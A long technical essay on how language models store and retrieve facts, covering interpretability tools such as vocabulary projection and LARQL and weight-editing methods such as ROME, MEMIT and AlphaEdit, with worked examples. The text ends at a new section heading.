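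The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by interfering with recall. It reduces later heads' attention to the subject's name, from which they normally extract the attribute. Ferrando and colleagues found the direction in the base model, before any training to decline questions, so later training probably repurposed an existing signal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's researchers found by tracing the connections between the model's internal features. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar entities switch that default off. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but it made up an answer when the researchers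 artificially activated the familiarity features.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the mechanism misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. The default refusal switches off, and the model has no accurate answer to give. This is why a model may decline to discuss an obscure person but invent details about a celebrity.

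In database terms, the signal indicates whether a key exists in the table, but the user needs to know whether a particular cell in that row has a value. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player as known if the model got his team and birthplace right, whatever it said about his height, so their definition doesn't make this distinction either. They also found directions that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict wrong answers, which may come closer to checking the cell. Even those would be statistical indicators, whereas a database can inspect the cell itself.

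### Facts that no document stated

An answer produced without a record can still be a correct inference. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues finetuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and use that to answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or having any of the distances in the prompt.

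Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers $(x, f(x))$ could state the function and calculate its inverse. These inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

A database that held the same distances and the coordinates of the known cities could also locate the unnamed one, but somebody would have to write a query to do the geometry. The network did it as a by-product of learning to predict distances. The quickest way to reduce the training loss was probably to make the vector for the unnamed city resemble the one for Paris, which already carried everything needed to predict the distances. That would also explain why models succeed here after failing to join two newly learned facts about Russ and Hay. Many documents pushed one vector in the same direction,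 whereas combining the facts about Russ and Hay would not have reduced the loss.

Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether removing dangerous information from training data is enough if hints remain scattered through other documents. Removal would be enough for a database, because a fact that nobody entered or derived isn't in it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues compared recall with inference by estimating which pretraining documents had most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer but tended to demonstrate a method, for instance with a formula or a piece of code. The same document often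 influenced the answers to many problems of the same kind.

Factual recall is thus closer to lookup than reasoning is, at least in its dependence on particular texts. But a correct answer on its own doesn't reveal which process produced it. Let $s$ now be the share of facts of some kind that a model has stored, and let $g$ be its chance of answering correctly without a record. If it always recalls what it has stored, then

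$$P(\text{stored}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

Suppose the model has stored half of the facts in question. If it can correctly guess a person's native language from their surname half the time, a correct answer means a 67% chance that the fact is stored. For a birthday, where a guess is right once in 365 attempts, the chance is 99.7%. For a sum that the model can always work out, a correct answer leaves the chance at 50%.

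## Can facts be read out of the weights without asking the model?

A database administrator can read a table's rows without running users' queries. The equivalent for a language model would be finding "Paris" in the weights without prompting the model. Researchers have a method for translating individual neurons into words, and Chris Hay's LARQL builds a database-style query language on it.

### Turning a neuron into a list of words

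In vocabulary projection, researchers multiply a neuron's value by the network's output matrix to rank the tokens that the neuron would promote. Geva and colleagues did this in their test of the key-value reading.

The method works because the residual stream is a sum, so each neuron makes its own contribution to the final scores. Let $e_w$ be the output matrix's row for token $w$, $v_i$ the value of neuron $i$, and $a_i$ the neuron's activation. Leaving out some rescaling, the neuron directly adds

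$$a_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$$

to the score for $w$. The part in brackets depends only on the weights. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with rows (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "London" and (0, 2) for "the". A neuron with the value (1, −0.5) gives them 2, 0.5 and −1, so its word list is "Paris, London, the".

Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that the top words on such lists often share a recognisable theme. In 2023 Dar and colleagues extended the projection to other weights, including those in the attention layers.

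A word list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers also read the vector and may use it for something else, which matters most for neurons in the early layers. In Gemma and most other recent models, the sign of the activation also matters. Their MLP layers give each neuron two input vectors, a gate $g_i$ and a second vector $u_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

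If the gate matches strongly but $x\cdot u_i$ is negative, the neuron in the toy example lowers the score for "Paris" and raises the score for "the". A reader can't tell from the word list alone whether the neuron will raise or lower a given word's score.

### DESCRIBE "France"

LARQL converts a model into a set of files called a vindex, short for "vector index". It treats each neuron as an edge in a graph that links one entity to another. The gate vector determines which entities the edge starts from, and the word list determines where it leads. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or about 348,000 possible edges.

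The command INFER runs the whole model on a prompt, INSERT adds an edge, and DESCRIBE lists the edges for an entity without running the model. *Mechanistic interpretability*, a set of personal notes that covers the tool, breaks DESCRIBE "France" into these steps:

1. Look up the token vector for "France", a list of 2,560 numbers.
2. In each layer from 14 to 27, multiply it by all 10,240 gate vectors and keep the ten neurons with the highest scores.
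3. For each of these neurons, look up the top word on its word list, which LARQL worked out when it built the vindex.
4. Look up the neuron in a separate file of relation names.
5. Merge the results that lead to the same word.

The documentation of *LARQL* prints this result:

| Relation | Word | Score | Layer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| capital | Paris | 1436.9 | 27 |
| language | French | 35.2 | 24 |
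| continent | Europe | 14.4 | 25 |
| borders | Spain | 13.3 | 18 |

The word "Paris" in this table comes from a neuron's value, and its score comes from how well that neuron's gate matches the vector for "France".

LARQL calls step 2 a nearest-neighbour search. The search compares the query with every gate vector in the layer, using the same multiplication that the MLP layer starts with. A database index, by contrast, normally saves the system from checking every row.

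The scores are hard to interpret. In the notes, the edge from France to Paris has a score of 9.2, the lowest of the four edges listed. In LARQL's own documentation, the same edge in the same layer has by far the highest score. The notes may describe a different version of the tool, but either way the score isn't a probability that the fact is true.

### Where the relation names come from

A neuron's weights contain an input pattern and an output vector, but no label such as "capital". LARQL's documentation marks all four France edges "(probe)" and describes the file of names as "probe-confirmed labels", but doesn't explain how the probe chooses a name. The labels clearly come from outside the weights, because LARQL can download them as a separate package with its own version number.

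In the notes, for example, the edge from France to Spain has the same score of 13.3 and the same layer, 18, but the relation is blank. The weights link France to Spain, and "borders" is somebody's interpretation of that link. It could equally mean "is also in Western Europe" or "often appears in the same list".

According to a summary of Hay's video *LLMs Are Databases*, the probe had labelled 1,785 of the roughly 348,000 neurons, or about 0.5%. The rest have word lists but no confirmed relation.

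Hay argues in the video that the model invented a relational schema from raw text, since nobody taught it that things have makers and places have capitals. Of the labelled neurons, 76 are labelled "manufacturer", 60 "league" and 52 "genre". The argument has some merit. LARQL also sorts relations into 512 types that it labels as discovered, so some of the grouping may come from the weights themselves. The linear formulas that Hernandez and colleagues found for about half of their relations also suggest that models treat some relations in a regular way.

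But the counts can't show how the model organises its knowledge. Probes usually start from lists of known facts, and those that do can only find relations that someone thought to include. A list with many manufacturers would tend to produce many "manufacturer" neurons. The labels also need checking against countries with different answers, because a neuron that promotes "French" for every European country would pass a test on France.

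One neuron in the video, number 9348 in layer 26, responds to Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain. Hay calls it a "Western nations" feature and attributes the sharing to compression, which fits the earlier account of superposition. If this neuron were a database row, it would have at least four keys.

A relation can also be spread over many neurons. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* examined relations between words in three models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. The signals were diffuse but stronger in the MLP layers than in attention, which gives some support for looking in the MLP layers. The link from a specific word to a general one, such as "dog" to "animal", had redundant copies and was hard to suppress. The reverse link depended on a more compact set of features. A tool that assigns one relation to one neuron could easily find one copy and miss the others.

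Even the words can be wrong if the tool uses the wrong vocabulary. The labels in Divinci AI's *Gemma 4 e2b*, a vindex of a newer Google model, use the token list of Qwen 2.5, a model from another company. Divinci AI warns that these labels are approximate. The gate vectors are correct, but a label can be wrong because the same token number can stand for different words in the two models.

### What the lookup leaves out

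DESCRIBE compares the raw token vector for "France" with gates in layers 14 to 27. In a real run, those layers receive a vector to which earlier layers have already added information. DESCRIBE also runs no attention layers, so it can't combine the separate tokens of a name such as "Michael Jordan".

The lookup also uses only the gate, not the second input vector, $u_i$. It can therefore find a neuron that seems to respond strongly to France without showing whether that neuron promotes or suppresses "Paris".

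LARQL's TRACE command shows more clearly where the answer comes from. It runs the full model on "The capital of France is" and measures how much attention and the MLP each add to the score for "Paris" in every layer. "Paris" becomes the top prediction in layer 24, where its probability rises from 2.4% to 71.4%. Attention adds 105.7 to the score in that layer, and the MLP adds 24.4. Over layers 22 to 26, attention adds a total of 198.4 and the MLPs add 227.8.

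Some of attention's share is probably information that MLP layers wrote at the word "France" and attention then copied to the end of the prompt. Even so, a graph made only of MLP neurons leaves out the attention step that moves the answer there.

TRACE also casts doubt on the strongest edge in the DESCRIBE table. That edge is in layer 27, but "Paris" already has a probability of 99.9% after layer 26, so the model could predict "Paris" for this prompt without the layer 27 neuron.

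According to the notes, another lookup, WALK, takes the raw vector for the last word of "The capital of France is" and finds "Paris" without using attention. This can't work as described, because the raw vector for "is" would be the same in a prompt about Spain. The three scores in the example (105.7, 94.4 and 83.1) also match numbers in LARQL's TRACE output, where two of them measure attention. WALK and TRACE are probably mixed up in the notes.

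Hay accepts that the neurons aren't enough. "One feature can't tell you what the capital of France is," he says in the video, and he credits the answer to all 34 layers working with attention. LARQL's documentation says DESCRIBE gives noisy results for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model whose weights are stored with only four bits each, and recommends INFER when users need accurate facts. But INFER is an ordinary run of the model, with a prompt as input and probabilities as output. DESCRIBE is more useful for finding neurons that might be worth testing than for establishing what a model knows.

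### Making Poseidon the capital of Atlantis

INSERT is the command that most resembles a database operation. In LARQL's main demonstration, a user adds the fact that the capital of Atlantis is Poseidon. Without any training, the tool gives one or more neurons new vectors so that they respond to the prompt about Atlantis and promote the new answer. After the change is written into the weights and loaded in a fresh session, the model assigns a probability of 56.91% to "Pose", the start of "Poseidon", following "The capital of Atlantis is", and 67.34% to "Paris" following "The capital of France is".

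The same documentation opens with an example in which "Paris" has a probability of 97.91%. If the two settings matched, the insertion would have raised the probability of an answer other than "Paris" from about 2% to 33%, a serious side effect for an operation meant to add one row about another place.

The two examples use different setups, however. In the opening example, the user has just inserted a different fact, that John Coyle lives in Colchester, and LARQL stores it in a separate patch on top of the original weights. The Atlantis figures come from a model with the change written into its weights. The documentation doesn't give the probability of "Paris" in the Atlantis setup before the insertion, so nobody can calculate the size of the side effect from these numbers.

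The video gives another pair of figures, 99.98% for "Poseidon" and 81% for "Paris". In May 2026 the developers fixed three errors in how LARQL loaded models, including a missing setting for Gemma 3. An earlier copy of the *LARQL* documentation has the same Atlantis and Paris percentages, so those measurements appear to predate the fixes.

INSERT's design is better evidence of a side effect than the percentages are. According to the video, a balancing step makes the new fact strong enough to produce the right answer but not so strong that it overrides the answers to questions about other capitals. The notes describe a strength setting with the same trade-off. A database doesn't need this setting, because adding a row for Atlantis can't change the row for France.

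A proper test would measure the model's recall of many capitals immediately before and after the insertion, changing nothing else. No independent group appears to have published such a test or checked the labels that DESCRIBE prints. The developers have a demonstration that inserts ten facts and retrieves all ten. They also compare a full run of a model in LARQL with a run in standard software, and after the May fixes the two agreed to within 0.01% on a measure of how well the model predicts text. This agreement is good evidence that INFER runs the model correctly, but it doesn't test whether a neuron labelled "capital" stores capitals.

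### Querying the network as a mathematical object

Database theorists have taken a different approach that avoids the problem of naming neurons. In *Query languages for neural networks*, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) study what formal queries can establish about a network. They base their query languages on first-order logic, which builds statements from phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

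A black-box language can refer only to the function $F$ that the network computes. Suppose a bank uses a network to turn an applicant's income into a credit score. A regulator might ask whether a higher income can ever lead to a lower score:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\;\big(x<y\ \wedge\ F(x)>F(y)\big)$$

The query covers every possible pair of incomes, which no amount of testing on examples could do. But it can't determine how many neurons the network has, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

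A white-box language treats the network as a graph of neurons joined by weighted connections and can add up weights. Grohe and colleagues regard it as an abstract form of SQL, the standard database language. One table can list each connection's source, target and weight, and another can list each neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its input. To calculate a layer's output, a query joins the connections to the incoming values, multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and the bias for each neuron, and applies the nonlinear function. Queries on the same tables can also examine the network's structure, for example by finding neurons with only tiny outgoing weights.

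Neither language can express everything that the other can. The white-box language ranges over a finite set of neurons, so it cannot directly express "for every possible input". The main result of Grohe and colleagues is that it can still answer such questions indirectly for an important class of networks, those with a fixed number of hidden layers and a piecewise linear activation function (one whose graph consists of straight segments). For these networks, a white-box query can replace any black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic.

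A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows why this is possible:

$$F(x)=\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)$$

A black-box query asks whether any real number $x$ makes $F(x)>0.9$. A white-box query can use the weights and biases to find where the graph bends, which is at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Since $F(0)=0$ and $F(1)=1$, the answer is yes. To rule out outputs above 1, the query also needs the slopes at the two ends. The graph is flat to the left of 0 and falls to the right of 1, so this finite calculation shows that the maximum over all real inputs is 1.

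The theorem doesn't cover a transformer like Gemma, whose attention layers multiply computed vectors together and apply softmax, which is curved. In a 2026 invited talk on logics for querying networks, Grohe also discussed fixed-point logics, which can repeat a step as often as needed. Repetition lets one query handle networks of any depth, but it doesn't make the functions they compute piecewise linear.

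Even if a query language covered transformers, its tables would not contain facts about the world. They would have columns for neurons and weights, but no row for France or column for capitals. A black-box query could check whether "Paris" gets the highest score after a particular prompt, but that is the same as asking the model. A white-box query could return neuron 5067 in layer 25, but somebody would still have to work out what that neuron means.

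The white-box language works like a real database for the weights themselves. A query for all neurons with a certain numerical property returns every such neuron, or an empty list if there are none. But an empty list shows only that no neuron has that property, not that the model never learned a particular fact, such as the capital of France.

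## How is a single fact changed in the weights?

Knowledge editing means changing a network's weights so that the answers that depend on a particular fact change and the others stay the same. It is the counterpart of updating a row in a database, but it doesn't require a readable list of the facts the network holds.

### What a successful edit has to do

Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers often test their methods on false facts like this one, because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so a new answer must come from the edit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, write the goal as

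$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the edited one and $y_e$ is the new answer. The scope usually contains the prompt used for the edit and other wordings of the same question. Researchers check four things:

- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".
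- Generalisation is the same share for other wordings, such as "You can visit the Space Needle in the city of".
- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts that still get the answer they got before the edit. Pike Place Market should stay in Seattle.
- Portability is the share of correct answers to questions whose answers follow from the edited fact. A visitor to the Space Needle would now need euros.

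The formula doesn't cover the fourth measure, because it allows only "dollars" as the answer to the question about currency if the question is out of scope, and only "Paris" if it is in scope. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives a more practical example, in which a model edited to change the US president should also name the new president's party.

Locality scores depend heavily on which unrelated prompts researchers choose. The question-answering benchmark zsRE picks them at random, and Meng and colleagues found that its scores barely change when an edit damages the model. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records with false facts to insert. They expected most of the damage to appear in subjects that had the same answer as the edited one, such as other landmarks in Seattle, so CounterFact tests those.

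### Families of editing methods

The simplest method is to finetune the model on the new fact, but this training includes nothing to keep other facts unchanged. When Meng and colleagues finetuned one layer of GPT-J on CounterFact edits, the model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, but it got nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong. Constrained finetuning, which limits how far any single weight can move, kept 78.6% of the neighbouring answers, but the new answer carried over to only 47.9% of the rewordings.

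A second family of methods learns how to edit. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a separate network, KnowledgeEditor, to predict the weight change that would alter one fact without affecting the others. It takes the prompt, the old answer and the new one as input, then rescales and shifts the gradient, which is the direction in which finetuning would move the weights. MEND, described in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), also learns to transform the gradient, but works on a compact factorised form of it. Both methods need their own training stage before they can make any edits.

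Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that matter for a fact, then calculate a change to them directly. Editing "knowledge neurons" is one such method, and it gave the poor results described earlier. The best-known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing.

The fourth family leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps the edits in a side memory. Yao and colleagues describe SERAC as storing each edit explicitly and using a classifier to detect whether a new prompt concerns one of them. If so, a second model answers using the stored edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE keeps a codebook of changes inside the model and adds to it over time. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes WISE as also having a second memory, which it divides up so that edits don't conflict.

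A side memory resembles a small database attached to a model. Its edits are easy to keep apart, but nothing connects them to the facts in the weights. For GPT-J on CounterFact, SERAC scored about 99% on each of the first three measures. On Yao and colleagues' questions that needed one further step of inference, it scored 5.5%, compared with 50.9% for ROME. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compared ten methods over a series of edits. GRACE's reliability was above 90%, while ROME, MEND and two other methods that alter the weights fell to almost zero. Only WISE showed any portability, with a score of about 10.

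### ROME, step by step

ROME treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, as the linear associative memory described earlier, with the list of neuron activations as the key. To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, ROME has to edit $W$ so that it returns a new value for the Space Needle's key.

ROME first finds that key, $k_*$. It uses the model to generate about 50 random openings, adds "Space Needle" to the end of each, and runs the model on the resulting short texts. It then averages the activations at the last token of the name, because they vary with the preceding words.

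Next, ROME looks for a value $v_*$ that will make the model answer "Paris". It leaves the weights alone and tries out different vectors $z$ as the layer's output at the last token of the name, improving $z$ by gradient descent. The loss to minimise is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z(\text{Paris}\mid x_j+p)\;+\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

In this formula, $P_z$ is the model's probability when $z$ replaces the layer's output, $p$ is the prompt about the city and $x_j$ is one of the random openings. The first term rewards a high probability for "Paris". The second compares the model's predictions before and after the substitution for the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when they match, so this term discourages edits that change what kind of thing the model predicts the Space Needle is.

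The second term is necessary because ROME records the key at the end of the name, before the relation appears in the prompt, so the same key is used to retrieve every fact about the Space Needle that this layer supplies. In database terms, the edit replaces the whole row to change one cell, and the second term explicitly protects only the general description in $p'$.

The last step puts the new pair into the matrix. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of everything the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ their values, and define

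$$C=KK^{\top}=\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$$

ROME assumes that training has already made $W$ the best fit to these pairs in the least-squares sense, which means that $WC=VK^{\top}$. It then looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat WK-V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*$$

The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, adds an unknown vector $L$ that enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

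$$\hat WC=VK^{\top}+Lk_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting $WC=VK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat W-W)C=Lk_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, gives the update:

$$\hat W=W+L\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Putting this back into the constraint $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ determines $L$:

$$L=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the new value and the one the matrix currently returns. The update is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which is where the method's name comes from. The update can still change every entry of $W$.

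### What C does

For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by $L\,(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k$. Ideally that dot product would be zero for every key except $k_*$. The matrix $C$ is the second moment of the ordinary keys and describes which directions they tend to point in. Multiplying $k_*$ by its inverse gives less weight to the most common of those directions.

The earlier toy memory shows the effect. Its leak-free matrix $W$ returns $(1,0)$ for the key $k_1=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the key $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose we want to change the first value to $(2,0)$, which means adding $(1,0)$ to it.

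An editor with no information about other keys could use the identity matrix for $C$. Then $C^{-1}k_1=(1,0)$, whose dot product with the second key is 0.6. The second key's output changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0.6,1)$, so it receives 60% of the change intended for the first key.

Building $C$ from both keys gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_1=(1,\,-0.75)$$

The dot product with the second key is now $0.6-0.6=0$. The edited matrix returns $(2,0)$ for the first key and still returns $(0,1)$ for the second.

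This works only because two keys fit into two dimensions. We now add a third key, $(0,1)$, whose correct value is what $W$ already returns for it, $(-0.75,\,1.25)$. With all three keys in $C$, the vector $C^{-1}k_1$ is $(0.82,\,-0.24)$. Dividing it by its dot product with $k_1$ gives the shares in the last row of this table.

| Keys used to build C | Change at first key | Change at second key | Change at third key |
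|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (identity matrix) | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| First and second | 100% | 0% | −75% |
| All three | 100% | 37% | −29% |

The edit that spared the second key damages the third the most. Using all three keys gives the smallest total damage, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the two neighbours (0.22, compared with 0.36 and 0.56), but it damages both. No choice of $C$ could leave both neighbours unchanged, because the row in the update would have to be perpendicular to both of their keys. In two dimensions only the zero vector is, and it would leave the first key unchanged too.

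A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of keys overlap far less than these do. But it also has far more keys than dimensions, and nobody has a list of them. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the layer's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. This protects ordinary keys on average but doesn't guarantee protection for any particular fact. A key that rarely occurs in the sample contributes little to $C$, so it gets little protection.

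The formula also fails if $C$ has no inverse. Yao and colleagues had this problem with Meta's open model OPT-13B, in which ROME succeeded on only 37% of CounterFact edits, compared with 99.8% in GPT-J.

### The results in 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, for the edited prompt and for rewordings of it. It also shows the percentage of neighbouring prompts for which the model still gave the original answer the higher probability.

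| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained finetuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method to do well in all three columns. The test is lenient, however, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. The average margin was 97.9 percentage points for the edited prompt but only 62.7 for rewordings of it.

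Results were similar when the models generated longer texts. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After KnowledgeEditor made the same change, the model placed Millikan in medicine too, and its text about Curie broke down into repetitions of "medicine".

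Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after ROME edits with text generated after constrained finetuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and didn't intend it for large-scale use. ROME makes one edit at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about which city the Space Needle is in doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit.

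### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches. MEMIT, as they called it, differs from ROME in two ways. ROME insists on the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT treats new and old facts alike and minimises the total squared error over both. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between their objectives. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the gaps between the new values and the current ones, the update is

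$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the second moment of the ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect them. In the toy memory, with $C_0$ built from the second and third keys, the first key gets 82% of the intended change, and the other two get 30% and −24%. The edit is incomplete, but it does less damage than ROME.

That compromise also appears in real models. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested both methods by making one edit after another. ROME's success rate was 100% until the model broke down, and MEMIT's was slightly lower.

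The second difference is that MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had identified as important. It first calculates what the residual stream should contain at the end of the subject's name after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates what remains after changing each layer, because every change alters the input to the layers above.

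After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the rewordings. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still the more probable one in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, which had to make the same edits one by one, scored between 50.2% and 50.4% on all three measures. Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score about the same, so ROME's edits had destroyed whatever the model had stored about these facts. MEND made its 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, compared with about seven and a half hours for MEMIT, but MEND's edits had almost no effect on the answers.

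### AlphaEdit: looking for unused directions

MEMIT has to balance new facts against old ones. Fang and colleagues tried to remove that conflict by confining each edit to directions that the old keys don't use. If $K_0$ contains the keys to protect, AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0=0$. Then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the protected outputs stay exactly the same. Mathematicians call the set of unused directions the null space of the keys.

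In the toy memory, if only the second key's output must stay the same, the null space contains the direction $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to that key. An edit along this direction changes the first key's output but not the second's. If the third key's output must also stay the same, no direction is left for the edit.

Fang and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. They estimated the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, many more than the number of dimensions. The keys used nearly every direction, though some only very slightly. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys point that way, is at most 0.01. As a result, the guarantee of unchanged outputs holds only approximately.

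AlphaEdit makes edits more reliably than MEMIT, but it still affects other facts. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and 94.2% on rewordings, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. However, the share of neighbouring answers that the model kept fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit, which suggests that the edits disturbed other stored knowledge.

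*BetaEdit* (2026) attributes the problem to approximating the null space. The protected keys usually leave no true null space, and treating weakly used directions as empty causes errors that grow as edits accumulate and often exceed MEMIT's. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that strict projection leaves too little room for new facts. It returns to a second-moment penalty, much like MEMIT's, to protect the original knowledge, and uses projection only to protect earlier edits.

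### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model keeps it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing to see how much each layer contributed to the answer, then used ROME to edit the fact at various layers. They measured success by how much of the possible gain in probability the new answer achieved:

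$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Contrary to the assumption, edits to a layer generally did not work better for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between how strongly tracing pointed to the layer and how well the edit worked was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to the usual early layers changed those facts just as well.

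The layer ROME edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in its scores, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this only to 94.8%. ROME doesn't need a precisely chosen layer, though. It averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer.

Nearly all edits succeeded, so there was also little variation in success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, including constrained finetuning, and with other measures of success, including scores on reworded prompts and on prompts about neighbouring subjects.

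They also tried other kinds of edit that seemed more likely to depend on where a fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it. Tracing still added very little. It helped most in an artificial task modelled on tracing itself, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer after the researchers had added noise to the subject's name, but even there it accounted for only about 3% more of the variation.

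Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in another layer. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so if layer 17 raises the score for "Seattle" by 4, an edit at layer 6 that raises the score for "Paris" by 10 can still change the answer to "Paris". The weights that produced "Seattle" may be unchanged. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. Meng and colleagues had used the success of ROME as evidence for their account of where GPT stores its facts.

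Causal tracing remains useful for choosing which token to edit at. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens, as tracing had suggested. When averaged over many facts, tracing effects can also correlate with the success of edits across layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 in the diffusion model LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with higher average tracing effects gave better edits. Neither result shows that tracing a single fact can identify where to edit that fact.

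Single traces are unstable, which may be part of the trouble. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

In practice, the best way to choose a layer is to try out edits. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of three models. Using one layer for all facts usually worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. For Llama 2 7B on CounterFact, the success rate was 99.95% with one layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger for Gemma 3 12B on a set of biographies, at 85.4% and 93.0%, but choosing the layer by causal tracing gave only 68.2%.

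Despite these results, the layers ROME and MEMIT use can be good places to write a new fact, even when the old one is stored elsewhere. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), mainstream methods still edit early MLP layers and take the key from the last token of the subject's name.

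## Do weight edits change what the model knows, or only one answer?

The high success rates for ROME and MEMIT mostly come from comparing the probabilities of two answers. Users see only the text a model writes, not these probabilities, and they may also ask about other things that depend on the edited fact.

### Letting the model finish its answer

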